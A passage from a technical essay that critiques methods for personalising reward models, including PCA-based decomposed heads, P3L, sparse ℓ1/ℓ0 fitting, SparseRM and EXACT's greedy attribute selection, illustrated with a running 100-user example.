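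Some of that lead may come from the opposites, which the paper describes only for the PCA heads. But PCA helped much more with Gemma-2-9B-it, a language model not trained as a reward model. There, uniform random heads scored 0.630, the single head 0.746, and PCA heads 0.796. (The paper's text gives PCA's gain over the single head as 26%, but these scores put it at 6.7%; 26% is the gain over the random heads.) So PCA does seem to find useful directions, and this matters more when the embedding comes from a model without preference training.

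The gains were smaller on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, where each category supplied 15 examples. The overall score rose from 0.733 to 0.814 on Gemma-2B and from 0.871 to 0.885 on Llama3-8B. Safety, which most users presumably want, benefited little. On Gemma-2B, the PCA heads scored 0.783 on safety, the single head 0.759, and uniform random heads 0.800. On Llama3-8B, the PCA heads scored 0.885 and the single head 0.891, a difference well within the variation between draws of examples.

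The researchers also tested the heads one at a time. The head with the most variance had the best overall accuracy on both models, but the best head for a particular category often ranked much lower. The paper numbers the heads from zero, in order of decreasing variance. For Gemma-2B, head 9 was best on humour, head 12 on storytelling and head 34 on scientific rigour. For Llama3-8B, head 37 was best on linguistic creativity. Keeping only the first ten heads would have lost three of these four.

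These winners look better than they are because the researchers picked them on the test data. If 100 heads guessed at random on 80 examples, the best would get about 64% right on average. That much luck cannot explain a score of 0.964 on humour, where the trained head scored 0.690, but it could easily affect which of two good heads scored higher.

Adding heads improved results up to about 100 heads, after which the gains levelled off. With only three examples, results were unstable and fewer heads could be better, probably because three examples are too few to tell good heads from bad ones. The researchers compared head counts on the same two benchmarks they used for the main tests, so the choice of 100 was not tested independently, as it would have been if they had picked it by cross-validation on other data.

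### Does fitting preferences lead to PCA?

Luo and colleagues also justify using PCA mathematically. They argue that, under certain conditions, the direction that best predicts people's choices is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, although they describe the connection as approximate. The argument has a sign error, and correcting it removes the connection.

They start with centred differences, so that the average of $z$ is zero, and look for the $w$ that maximises

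$$J(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln \sigma(w^\top z)\big] - \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions under the Bradley–Terry model, and the second penalises large weights. At the maximum, the slope is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\sigma(w^\top z))\,z\big] - 2\lambda w = 0$$

When $w^\top z$ is small, $1-\sigma(x)$ is approximately $\tfrac12 + cx$, where $c$ is a constant. The average of $z$ is zero, so the $\tfrac12$ drops out. This leaves $c\,\Sigma w = 2\lambda w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which looks like the equation for an eigenvector.

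The paper does not give a value for $c$. Since the slope of $1-\sigma(x)$ at zero is $-\tfrac14$, the equation is $\Sigma w = -8\lambda w$. A nonzero $w$ would require a negative variance, so the only solution is $w = 0$, a reward model that gives every response the same reward.

Even without the approximation, no $w$ does better than $w=0$. The function $\ln\sigma$ is concave, so if the average of $w^\top z$ is zero, the average of $\ln\sigma(w^\top z)$ cannot exceed $\ln\sigma(0)$, its value at $w=0$. Centring has subtracted the average difference between what people choose and what they reject, which is what the model needed to learn. Fixing the length of $w$ at one, as the researchers do earlier in the argument, rules out $w=0$. But the best direction is then, to the same order of approximation, the one with the least variance, while PCA keeps the directions with the most.

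Now suppose we leave the differences uncentred. Let $m$ be the average of $z$ and $S$ the average of $zz^\top$, known as the second-moment matrix. The condition becomes $\tfrac12 m - \tfrac14 Sw - 2\lambda w = 0$, so

$$w = 2\,(S + 8\lambda I)^{-1} m$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The mean difference $m$ now does most of the work. For a given mean difference, a direction with more variance gets a smaller weight, because the pairs disagree more about it.

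Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, study steering, which changes a language model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations. In an extreme case they describe, every desired response differs from its undesired partner by the same vector. The mean difference then recovers that vector exactly, but PCA of the differences finds nothing because they have no variance. In their multiple-choice tests on seven behaviours, the mean difference beat PCA every time, for example by 90% to 68% on accepting correction. Steering is a different task from predicting preferences, but these results show that the direction with the most variance can miss what separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones.

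The matrix $S$ also does not depend on which responses people chose, because swapping the chosen and rejected responses changes $z$ to $-z$ but leaves $zz^\top$ unchanged. The covariance matrix is $S - mm^\top$, so choices affect it only through the mean $m$, which centring removes. If everyone had made the opposite choice every time, PCA would have produced the same directions. The filter in Decomposed Reward Models therefore measures variance between the options, and preferences affect the result mainly when the method weights the heads for a user.

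There is still a reasonable case for such a filter. Suppose a user's true weight on a dimension is $w^*_k$ and the variance of the score differences is $s_k$. When differences in reward are small, the formula above gives a fitted weight of about

$$w_k \approx w^*_k\,\frac{s_k}{s_k + 8\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.005$, a user in the 100-user example would have a fitted weight of about 1 on accuracy instead of 2, while a weight of 1 on brevity would only drop to about 0.99. The penalty shrinks the accuracy weight more because the options barely differ in accuracy, so the user's choices contain little information about that weight. A PCA filter is a cruder version of this penalty, since it leaves the weights on some directions unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

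PCA is a heuristic for finding dimensions that the data can measure. It may remove a lot of noise, but when Wojtowicz and colleagues compared PCA directions with named dimensions, they found that variance is a poor indicator of importance.

### A version for control tasks

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to control tasks, such as driving a simulated car or moving a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. In this version, called Preference-PCA Pluralistic Learning (P3L), the options are trajectories, which record what the car or robot did at each step. These tasks had no pretrained reward model, so P3L first trains a network to produce embeddings.

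P3L has two versions. The anonymous version hides different parts of a trajectory and trains the network to give the resulting copies similar embeddings, while keeping different trajectories apart. The other version uses the annotators' identities to pull together trajectories that the same person preferred and push apart those that different people preferred. Using these identities changes what the variance represents, because trajectories spread out along directions that distinguish one person's preferences from another's.

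P3L then follows Luo and colleagues in subtracting the embeddings, running PCA, keeping both signs and weighting the directions using a new user's choices. Next, it uses reinforcement learning to train a controller that maximises the user's reward. The controller can be used to test whether the reward leads to the right behaviour, as well as whether it predicts choices.

All the users were simulated, and each cared about one objective. In the hardest version of the kitchen, for example, one user wanted the robot to open the microwave and another wanted it to move the kettle. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest sets of tasks.

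| | Two tasks: choices predicted | Two tasks: robot succeeded | Four tasks: choices predicted | Four tasks: robot succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 50% | 27% | 55% | 0% |
| P3L, anonymous | 90% | 33% | 72% | 5% |
| P3L, annotators known | 100% | 83% | 78% | 66% |

With four tasks, the two versions of P3L differed by only six percentage points in how accurately they predicted choices, but the robot almost never did what the user wanted when the annotators were anonymous. A reward can be good enough to compare recorded trajectories but not to produce the right one, so held-out accuracy alone would not have revealed most of this failure.

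The directions did generalise to some new users. In a simulated reaching task with four goals, Kalra and colleagues trained P3L on three users and adapted it to the fourth with 30 choices. Across the four possible splits, the anonymous version predicted an average of 94% of the new user's choices, and the version with known annotators predicted all of them.

Someone still has to set the number of components in P3L in advance, which the researchers list as a limitation. They used one component per task for kitchens with two, three and four tasks, but two components for the four-goal reaching task and ten for a simulated humanoid with five objectives. They chose these numbers by comparing results, and could not have set them from the number of objectives alone.

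The driving task also included a user who cared only about avoiding collisions. Both versions of P3L predicted this user's choices better than the single reward model did (73% and 84%, compared with 65%), but the cars they trained were worse at avoiding collisions. Each collision lowered the score by 1 point, and the average scores were −20.5 for anonymous P3L, −11.0 for P3L with known annotators and −6.3 for the single reward model. Results varied a lot between runs. The researchers suspect that the recorded drives differed too little in how well they avoided collisions. If so, a dimension that was important to the user had low between-option variance.

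### Variance between users

Since personalisation is about differences between people, it may seem better to filter by between-user variance. For the 100-user example, this gives:

| Preference dimension | Mean weight | Between-user variance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2 | 0 |
| Brevity | 0 | 1 |
| Warmth | 0 | 0.25 |
| Screen-reader-friendly layout | 0.03 | 0.0891 |

The variance for layout is the average squared weight, 3²/100 = 0.09, minus the square of the mean, which gives 0.0891. A filter that keeps the top two dimensions therefore keeps brevity and warmth, the same two that between-option variance would keep. It drops accuracy because all 100 users value it equally. It also drops layout, even though the user who relies on a screen reader puts more weight on layout than anyone puts on any other dimension.

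For that user, a typical layout difference of 0.5 changes the reward by 1.5. If two answers differ only in this way, the user picks the one with the better layout 82% of the time, but a model without layout predicts 50%. If three users shared this need, the between-user variance would be 0.26, and layout would rank just above warmth. Whether the filter keeps a dimension that one user needs therefore depends on how many others need it too.

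Variance between users cannot distinguish a value that everyone shares from a feature that everyone ignores. Users' weights on accuracy have zero variance, but so would their weights on whether an answer contains an even number of words, which nobody cares about. The mean weight can distinguish the two, but a filter based only on variance doesn't use it.

Units affect this ranking too. If the designer divided all the layout scores by 4, the user's weight would have to rise from 3 to 12 to keep the rewards the same. The between-user variance would rise to 1.43, putting layout first. The product of the two kinds of variance does not depend on the units, but it still ranks brevity first at 4, warmth second at 0.25, layout third at 0.022 and accuracy last at zero.

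A real system also has to estimate the weights, and errors in the estimates can look like differences between users. Suppose the system fits each user separately, with no penalty, to $n$ comparisons. The error variance of each fitted weight is then at least about $4/(n s_k)$, where $s_k$ is the variance of score differences on that dimension. With 100 comparisons per user, this minimum is about 0.01 for brevity but 1 for accuracy, because the answers differ so little in accuracy. The fitted weights on accuracy would appear to vary about as much as those on brevity, even though all users give accuracy the same weight.

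A naive filter might then keep accuracy by mistake and give each user a personal weight for it that is mostly error. Subtracting the expected error from the observed variance would fix that, but it would also make the filter more likely to drop accuracy, along with any other value that everyone shares.

### Shared weights and rare needs

One response is to filter only the user profile, so that accuracy keeps its shared weight of 2. This suits values people hold in common. The system can also estimate one shared weight more precisely than 100 personal ones, because it can pool all 10,000 comparisons, which cuts the error variance for accuracy from about 1 to about 0.01.

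In real data, the shared part may even account for most of the improvement in predictions. On the Community Alignment dataset, the shared direction that Eldagla and colleagues fitted predicted choices about three percentage points better than the original reward model, and adding personal deviations made no measurable difference.

However, a PCA filter may already have discarded the direction that measures accuracy, so the shared weight has nothing to multiply. Reweighting had limited success when Lee and colleagues adapted a set of trained heads to judgments about harmlessness. Accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but a model fine-tuned on harmlessness data reached 73%. Part of that gap probably reflects the difference in the amount of data, but the researchers also note that reweighting cannot recover a preference outside the span of the heads. A designer could protect common values by keeping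 the original reward head as a separate term with a fixed weight and filtering only the directions used for personal adjustments.

This does little for the screen-reader user, who needs the personal weight on layout that the filter removed. The shared weight would be the mean, 0.03, so a typical difference in layout would change the reward by 0.015. The model would predict that the user picks the better layout 50.4% of the time, but the true figure is 82%.

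PCA has a similar effect on minority tastes in real preference data. *When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative* (Liu, Baek and Eliassi-Rad, 2023) applied it to the listening habits of 1,867 users of the music service LastFM, covering 1,529 artists. Halving the error in reconstructing how much people listened to each artist took an average of 78 components for the most popular tenth of artists and 455 for the least popular tenth. A system that kept only the first 100 components would represent popular tastes fairly well but lose much of the information about unusual ones.

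Liu and colleagues address this by giving less popular artists more weight when choosing the components. A similar adjustment could help with rare preferences, but the designer would have to decide how much extra weight to give them and would need some data about them.

The system could also keep any dimension on which at least one user has a large weight. In the example, this works only if each user supplies enough comparisons. With 100 comparisons each, the error in a fitted weight on layout has a standard deviation of at least 0.4. Among the 99 users who don't care about layout, the largest weight arising by chance would be about 1, so the screen-reader user's weight of 3 would stand out. With ten comparisons each, the largest would be about 3.2, and the system could not distinguish the user who needs the layout from one whose choices happened to favor it.

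## Scoring dimensions by how well they explain choices

The variance filters drop screen-reader-friendly layout because they ignore how well a dimension explains any one person's choices. A relevance score can measure this directly, as the improvement in predicting a user's choices when the model includes the dimension. From here on, $j$ labels a dimension and $k$ is the number of dimensions kept. If a model already contains a set of dimensions $A$, the relevance of dimension $j$ to a user is

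$$R(j \mid A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ln P_{A\cup\{j\}}(\text{choice } i) - \ln P_{A}(\text{choice } i)\Big]$$

Here $P_A$ is the probability that a model using the dimensions in $A$ assigns to the user's choice. A model that treats every choice as a coin flip has an average log probability of $\ln 0.5$, or −0.69. If adding a dimension raises the probability of each of the user's choices to 0.77, the average rises to −0.26, so the dimension has a relevance of 0.43. The choices used for scoring should be held out from fitting.

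A dimension's relevance depends on which other dimensions are in the model, so duplicates are a problem here too. "Brevity" and "conciseness" each add nothing to a model that already contains the other. A selector that scored each dimension by what it adds to all the others, then dropped every dimension that scored zero, would lose both.

When scores on different dimensions are independent, the expected improvement from dimension $j$ is at most $w_j^2 s_j/8$ per choice, where $w_j$ is the user's weight on that dimension and $s_j$ is the variance of its score differences between options. The improvement is close to this bound when reward differences are small, so $w_j^2 s_j$ is a rough relevance score. But the weights are unknown, and a system often has to estimate them from fewer choices than there are candidate dimensions.

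### Sparse fitting

One way to make this possible is to assume that most of the user's weights are zero. The $\ell_0$ constraint imposes this directly. It looks for the weights that make the choices most probable while allowing at most $k$ of them to be non-zero:

$$\max_w \sum_i \ln P_w(\text{choice } i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert w\rVert_0 \le k$$

Here $\lVert w\rVert_0$ is the number of non-zero weights. In general, solving this means fitting a separate model to every subset of dimensions, and there are about $10^{54}$ ways to pick 20 from 4,096.

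The $\ell_1$ penalty is a practical substitute. It minimises the average loss plus $\beta\sum_j |w_j|$, where the loss on a choice is minus the log of its predicted probability. The penalty pulls every nonzero weight towards zero with the same strength $\beta$, so a weight ends up at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero would lower the average loss by more than the penalty it adds. A squared penalty pulls less strongly as a weight shrinks, so it makes weights small without removing them. A computer can find the best weights for the $\ell_1$ penalty efficiently, and the designer has to choose $\beta$ but doesn't need to know $k$.

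Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, show that without sparsity, the best achievable error with $d$ dimensions and $n$ comparisons is of order $d/n$. If only $k$ weights are non-zero, it falls to order $k\log(d/k)/n$, and the $\ell_0$ constraint achieves this. For $d = 4096$ and $k = 20$, $k\log(d/k)$ is about 106, compared with 4096 for $d$. Ignoring constants, a sparse method would need roughly 38 times fewer comparisons for the same error.

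The logarithm reflects how many comparisons a system needs to find out which dimensions matter. Each comparison supplies at most one bit of information, and identifying one subset out of $10^{54}$ takes about 179 bits. Even a perfectly consistent user would have to make at least 179 choices before a system could always identify the right 20 dimensions.

The result assumes that rewards are linear in known scores, that the other weights are exactly zero, not just small, and that weights and score differences are bounded. Choices must also be random in a suitable way, as they are under the Bradley–Terry model. For the $\ell_0$ constraint, the data must not contain small groups of dimensions that are linearly redundant. The $\ell_1$ penalty only guarantees an error of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ in general, so halving the error can take four times as many comparisons rather than twice as many. It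 achieves the faster rate of $k\log d/n$ under a stricter condition, which fails if a relevant dimension has an exact duplicate, as "brevity" would if "conciseness" always had the same score. In the example, $20 \times \ln(4096)$ is about 166, so the saving is still about 25-fold.

The constants are large, though. When reward differences lie between −1 and 1, the multiplier in the bound for the $\ell_0$ constraint is about 1,300. A squared error can't exceed 4 in that case, but the bound only drops below 4 after more than 30,000 comparisons. The rates show how data requirements grow with the number of dimensions, but the bounds are too loose for deciding how many questions to ask a user.

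The definition of error matters too. Yao and colleagues average the squared error in the predicted reward difference over the pairs in the data:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((\hat w - w^*)^\top z_i\big)^2$$

where $\hat w$ is the fitted weight vector, $w^*$ is the true one and $z_i$ is the vector of score differences in pair $i$. If no pair differs in accuracy, the fitted weight on accuracy could be completely wrong without adding to this error. (The stricter condition for the $\ell_1$ penalty also gives a bound on errors in the weights themselves, but it rules out data like these.)

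The researchers tested the $\ell_1$ penalty on reward models built from two small language models. When they froze Llama-3.2-1B and trained only the 2,048 weights in its reward head, using up to a few thousand comparisons, the penalty improved held-out accuracy by at least 3%. When they trained the whole network and penalised only the head, the improvement was 0.9%. That figure slightly overstates the gain because it comes from the peak of a curve fitted to accuracy at different values of $\beta$, although the penalty helped across a wide range of values. The smaller gain makes sense because training the whole network can change the features, which makes selecting among them less important.

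The frozen model kept 92 of its weights (about 4.5%) with 800 comparisons from one dataset and 154 (about 7.5%) with 3,200. The researchers set $\beta$ to $0.5/\sqrt n$, so four times as much data halved the penalty, and the model kept dimensions with weaker effects. The number of dimensions kept therefore depends partly on the amount of data and isn't an estimate of how many dimensions people care about.

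These experiments used one reward model fitted to everyone's choices. They didn't test whether the penalty works with a few dozen choices from one person, where sparsity would help most.

### Are people's preferences sparse?

There is some evidence that each person considers only a few attributes. Liao, Lall and colleagues (2025) surveyed 30 people for *High-dimensional Regret Minimization*, which develops a way to find someone's favourite item in a large database. Participants compared some options and marked the attributes they considered, as many as they liked. The cars had 57 attributes, the houses 33 and the basketball players 104. Across the three datasets, more than 80% of participants considered at most five attributes. For cars, 12 of the 30 considered exactly three, and the most popular attributes were fuel economy, model year and engine displacement.

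This supports sparsity for each person, but not for the population. If 30 people each care about three attributes, their combined list could contain from three to 90. A single reward model for everyone may need many dimensions even if each person cares about only a few.

People may also fail to notice or report what influences them. As with the family car, they have little reason to mark safety if all the options are equally safe. Liao and colleagues cite psychological research on a rule called "take the best", in which people decide by the most important attribute that differs between the options and ignore the rest. A buyer who follows this rule might compare cars on price alone and consider safety only when two cost the same. Safety would look irrelevant in most of this buyer's choices, but that wouldn't mean its weight was zero.

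Sparsity is also harder to assume for chatbot answers than for cars, because an embedding has no column for tone the way a table of cars has one for fuel economy. Whether a preference is sparse depends on the axes. Suppose a user has a weight of 1 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If we describe the answers using two axes at 45 degrees to these, the same preference has a weight of about 0.71 on each, so it is no longer sparse. Unless the embedding's axes happen to line up with what people care about, an $\ell_1$ penalty favors sparse weights on the wrong axes.

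### Looking for better axes

One way to find more suitable axes is to use a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that rewrites another network's internal representation as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. Each feature has its own direction in the original representation, and researchers can often match the feature to a recognisable idea. A feature "fires" when its value is above zero.

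Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) use these features in *SparseRM*, a small reward model. For each feature, they subtract how often it fires on rejected responses from how often it fires on chosen ones. They keep the 128 features with the largest positive differences and the 128 with the largest negative ones. SparseRM then measures how far a response's representation points along the direction of each of these 256 features, and a small network turns the results into a reward.

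The table shows how often reward models with different inputs predicted the preferred response correctly. All of them used the language model Gemma-2-9B-it.

| Input to the reward model | Safety | Attempts to provoke harmful answers | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| The entire representation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

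The selected directions beat random ones by 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points, so the difference in firing rates helps find relevant features. But random directions also did well, and using the entire representation was at least as accurate as using only the selected directions.

Selection seemed more useful when Liu and colleagues used the reward models to filter training data for a language model. Filtering with the selected directions did better than filtering with the entire representation on all three tasks, by 0.3 to 1.2 points. They attribute this to the selected directions changing less between the original data and the language model's own responses. The differences are small, but this is a plausible reason to select dimensions even when doing so doesn't improve held-out accuracy.

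The firing-rate score doesn't measure how strongly a feature fires, so a feature that fires on every response, but more strongly on the chosen ones, gets a score of zero. The method also scores each feature separately, so two features that do nearly the same thing can both get high scores.

A bigger problem for personalisation is that opposite preferences cancel in pooled data, as they do when a network learns features without rater IDs. In the 100-user example, features for brevity and warmth would fire equally often on chosen and rejected responses, and only accuracy would clearly stand out. Pooling suits safety and truthfulness, where the researchers tested the method. For personal preferences, a system would have to calculate firing rates separately for each user, and would need enough choices from each one.

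### Greedy selection for each request

*EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) selects dimensions from one person's choices, with a different set for each request. It starts from 42 named attributes, such as "concise", "formal", "empathetic" and "old-fashioned". It adds a line listing the selected attributes to the user's request before the language model answers. It doesn't need a reward model or any further training.

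Suppose a user made request $x$ and preferred response $y_w$ to response $y_l$. EXACT looks for the attributes that most increase the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one:

$$F(A) = \ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x, A)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x, A)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x, A)$ is the probability that the language model writes response $y$ when the attributes in $A$ are added to request $x$. If adding "concise" makes the preferred response 20 times as probable and the other response twice as probable, $F$ is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3.

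EXACT searches greedily. It tries each attribute alone and keeps the best one, then tries adding each of the others to it, and repeats this until it has $k$ attributes. Each evaluation requires running the language model on both responses. With 40 candidates and three picks, the greedy search takes 40 + 39 + 38 = 117 evaluations, whereas checking every set of three would take 9,880.

A greedy search can miss attributes that work best together. Suppose attribute P scores 3 alone, while Q and R score 2 each. P scores 4 when paired with either of them, but Q and R together score 6. With two picks, the greedy search takes P first and ends up with 4 instead of the 6 available from Q and R.

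The submodularity ratio $\gamma$ measures how strong such effects can be. For any starting set and any group of attributes that might be added to it, we take the sum of the gains from adding them one at a time and divide it by the gain from adding them all together. The ratio $\gamma$ is the smallest value this can take, up to a maximum of 1. In the example, Q and R gain 2 + 2 = 4 separately and 6 together, which gives $\gamma = 2/3$. If $S_k$ is the greedy set and $S^*$ is the best set of at most $k$ attributes, then

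$$F(S_k) \ge (1 - e^{-\gamma})\,F(S^*)$$

With $\gamma = 2/3$, the greedy set is guaranteed at least 49% of the best score, and in the example it gets 67%. The guarantee rises to 63% when $\gamma = 1$ and falls toward zero as $\gamma$ approaches zero. $\gamma$ is near zero when attributes are useless alone but valuable together.

The guarantee also requires that adding an attribute never lowers $F$, which is doubtful for instructions that might include both "concise" and "storyteller". Yu and colleagues suggest adding only attributes that raise the score. That keeps the score from falling during the greedy search, but the proof also needs the assumption to hold for sets the search never visits. The better evidence comes from a dataset of summaries, where the researchers checked every set of three attributes and found that the greedy sets achieved between 91% and 97% of the best score, depending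 on the language model.

A set of attributes can score highly without being the reason for the user's choice. EXACT selects three attributes using a single comparison. If the preferred response is shorter, more formal and more polite than the other, one choice is not enough to tell which of these differences mattered, or whether the user was reacting to something else. EXACT also cannot select accuracy, which isn't among the 42 attributes.

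### Preferences that change with the request

EXACT stores each past request with the attributes it selected. When the user makes a new request, EXACT finds the most similar past request by embedding and reuses its attributes. Yu and colleagues designed it this way to handle what they call contextual preference shifts, in which the same person prefers different styles for different requests.

In one example, a user who wanted to cook lasagne preferred a response with ingredients and numbered steps, but preferred flowing prose to a numbered list when asking for last-minute study tips. However, the rejected lasagne response only remarked that there are many great recipes, so the user may have wanted a recipe and had no particular preference for lists. In another example, a user preferred the longer of two summaries for one post and the shorter one for another. This could be a real shift in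 preference, but people with fixed preferences also sometimes make inconsistent choices.

The paper reports that different requests from the same user led to different sets of attributes. This doesn't establish that the user's preferences changed between requests, since sets selected from single comparisons would vary a lot even if the preferences stayed the same.

The paper also includes a theorem supporting retrieval, which assumes that requests fall into clearly separated topics. As the amount of data grows, an average over one topic gets closer to that topic's centre, while an average over all topics stays a fixed distance from the centre of any topic. But the theorem is about the embeddings of the requests, not the user's preferences. It also concerns an average over all past requests on a topic, whereas EXACT uses only the nearest one.

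The same trade-off applies to preferences, so splitting the data by topic isn't always better. Suppose a user's weight on brevity is $1+\delta$ for recipes and $1-\delta$ for study tips, and the system has ten comparisons on each topic. With the brevity scores from the 100-user example, fitting each topic separately gives an error variance of at least about 0.1. Pooling the topics halves this to 0.05 but adds a squared bias of $\delta^2$. Separate weights are therefore better only if $\delta$ is greater than about 0.22. With less data on each topic, $\delta$ would have to be larger for separate weights to be better.

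The main experiments compared EXACT, which selected three attributes per request, with three other methods: adding the user's past choices to the prompt, tuning a reward model on those choices, and Drift, which gives each attribute a numerical weight for the user. The table shows the percentage of held-out choices each method predicted correctly on the PRISM dataset and the dataset of summaries.

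| Method | PRISM: Llama | PRISM: Gemma | PRISM: Qwen | Summaries: Llama | Summaries: Gemma | Summaries: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past choices in the prompt | 57.2 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 57.5 | 63.6 | 54.0 |
| Reward model for each user | 54.8 | 58.9 | 49.6 | 54.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |
| Drift | 59.0 | 61.3 | 56.2 | 58.7 | 58.2 | 55.6 |
| EXACT | 66.6 | 65.9 | 66.4 | 65.1 | 66.0 | 60.3 |

EXACT did best in five of the six comparisons, but the PRISM results warrant caution. Each run on PRISM used ten users with about 20 choices each and held out a fifth of the choices, about 40, for testing. With so few test choices, chance alone should make the results vary by around 7 percentage points between runs. The paper reports standard deviations of less than 1 point for EXACT, which is hard to explain.

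Another problem is that the paper defines a correct prediction in two ways. In the main results, a prediction is correct if the method gives the preferred response a higher score or probability than the other. In a separate test of retrieval, it is correct if adding the attributes raises the preferred response's probability relative to the other's, even if the other is still more probable. Yet EXACT's results on summaries with Llama and Gemma are identical in the two sets of results. If the main results use the second definition, they are not directly comparable with those for the method that only adds past choices to the prompt.

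The retrieval test compared EXACT with a version that used the same attributes for all of a user's requests. Retrieval raised accuracy from 57.4% to 65.1% with Llama, from 57.2% to 66.0% with Gemma and from 54.2% to 60.8% with Qwen. The fixed set had the highest score on the training data. If this means the set that scored highest on a single comparison, it would be a weak baseline, and a set selected using all of the user's comparisons together might have done better.

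Another language model, Gemini-3-Flash, also read each user's past choices and judged which new responses the user would prefer. It picked EXACT's responses over ordinary ones between 72% and 78% of the time, and Drift's between 66% and 69% of the time. The users did not judge the new responses.

EXACT may well be useful when someone repeatedly makes similar requests. For an unfamiliar request, the nearest past one may be barely relevant, and a selector trained on many users could work better.

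### Soft weights

A system can also keep every dimension and weight each in proportion to $e^{-\text{loss}}$, as Decomposed Reward Models do. Two dimensions with losses of 0.5 and 0.8 then differ in weight by a factor of only $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35. If one dimension out of 50 has a loss of 0.5 and the rest have losses of 0.8, the best one gets 2.7% of the total weight, compared with 2% under equal weighting, so this method hardly selects for it.

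Lee and colleagues sum the losses over the user's choices, which puts much more weight on the best dimension. If 0.5 and 0.8 are average losses per choice, that dimension gets 8% of the weight after five choices and 89% after 20.

Lee and colleagues interpret this as a form of Bayesian updating. The system starts by assigning equal probability to every head, then shifts probability towards those that best predict the user's choices. This makes sense when each head is a complete guess at what the user wants, as in their system, but less sense when each head represents only one dimension and the user cares about several.

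The user who needs a screen-reader-friendly layout shows why. Suppose one head predicts this user's choices from brevity alone and another from layout alone, each using the user's true weight. If score differences are normally distributed, their average losses are about 0.55 and 0.64. Using average losses gives brevity only about 1.1 times as much weight as layout. Summing the losses over 100 choices gives it thousands of times as much, so layout has almost no influence. Neither result accurately describes a user who cares about both. Fitting the weights together, as sparse methods do, avoids this because layout gains weight by explaining choices that brevity cannot.

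With summed losses, a single mistaken choice can also change a head's weight too much. If a head gives a probability of 0.01 to something the user chose by accident, the head's weight falls to a hundredth of its previous value. Lee and colleagues therefore use a loss of 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. A head that predicts four out of five choices correctly then has about 2.7 times the weight of one that predicts three correctly, and no single choice can change the ratio between two heads' weights by more than this factor.

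### Relevance in the 100-user example

The table shows the squared weight times the between-option variance for each dimension, first for the user who needs the layout and then averaged over all 100 users.

| Preference dimension | Relevance to the layout user | Average relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2² × 0.04 = 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Brevity | 1² × 4 = 4 | 4 |
| Warmth | 0.5² × 1 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
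| Screen-reader-friendly layout | 3² × 0.25 = 2.25 | 0.0225 |

A selector that keeps two dimensions for each user would now keep brevity and layout for this user, and brevity and warmth for everyone else. This clearly improves on the variance filters, which dropped layout for everyone, because the selector calculates relevance separately for each user. If it used average relevance to choose one list for the whole population, layout would rank last.

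For the layout user, accuracy ranks last, even though the user gives it more weight than brevity or warmth. The answers in the data seldom differ much in accuracy, so it explains few of the user's choices. Adding answers from a less reliable chatbot could raise the variance of the accuracy differences to 1. The relevance of accuracy would then rise from 0.16 to 4, tying with brevity, even though the user's preferences hadn't changed.

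An $\ell_1$ penalty has the same effect. When reward differences are small, a dimension keeps a non-zero weight only if $|w_j|\,s_j$ is greater than about $4\beta$. With the setting $\beta = 0.5/\sqrt n$ that Yao and colleagues used, accuracy would need at least 625 comparisons from this user to keep a non-zero weight, while layout would need eight. Because the penalty depends on units, rescaling every score to have the same variance would reduce the minimum for accuracy to 25. Accuracy would still be the first dimension dropped as the penalty increased.

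Calculating relevance for each request could sometimes help. For example, if one answer contains a serious error and scores a full unit lower on accuracy, the user's reward changes by 2, as much as it does for a typical difference in brevity. Accuracy would then be highly relevant to that choice. But a system that retrieves dimensions from similar past requests would benefit only if one of those requests had also produced an answer with a serious error.

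Relevance has the same weakness as a swing weight, so storing the weight and the between-option variance separately is useful here too. A designer who sees a low score for accuracy could then check whether users don't care about accuracy or the options differed too little in accuracy to show that they do. The difference matters most when a system uses the reward to write new answers, which may vary in accuracy far more than the old ones did.

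## Training the selector

EXACT infers which dimensions matter to a user from that user's past choices alone. A selector trained on many users can do better for a new user because it can learn which dimensions usually matter, which ones tend to matter together, and which requests make them relevant.

The training data are choices from many users. For each user, the designer uses some choices as a history and the rest as targets to predict. The selector, usually a neural network, takes the history and the text of a target request. It outputs either a relevance score for each dimension or a mask, with ones for the dimensions to keep and zeros for the rest. A reward model then predicts the target choice from the kept dimensions. Training adjusts the selector to improve these predictions, with a penalty on the number of dimensions kept. For a new user, the trained network stays fixed and takes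 that user's history as input.

The history must not include the targets. Otherwise, the selector could keep whichever dimensions happened to separate the options in those pairs, and its apparent success would not carry over to new choices. The history can contain text as well as choices. In the 100-user example, one message that mentions a screen reader would be better evidence about layout than ten choices between answers.

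### Why a hard decision blocks training

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which at each step computes how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. Suppose the selector outputs a number $a_j$ for dimension $j$ and keeps the dimension if $a_j$ is above zero. Moving $a_j$ from −0.5 to −0.4 changes neither the mask nor the loss, so the gradient is zero and $a_j$ doesn't change.

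One solution is to make the decision random and let the selector set the probability of keeping each dimension. The average loss then changes smoothly with that probability, but its gradient is hard to estimate. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) points out that estimates from randomly drawn masks are very noisy. A simpler "straight-through" method makes a hard decision but computes the gradient as if there were no threshold, which biases the estimate.

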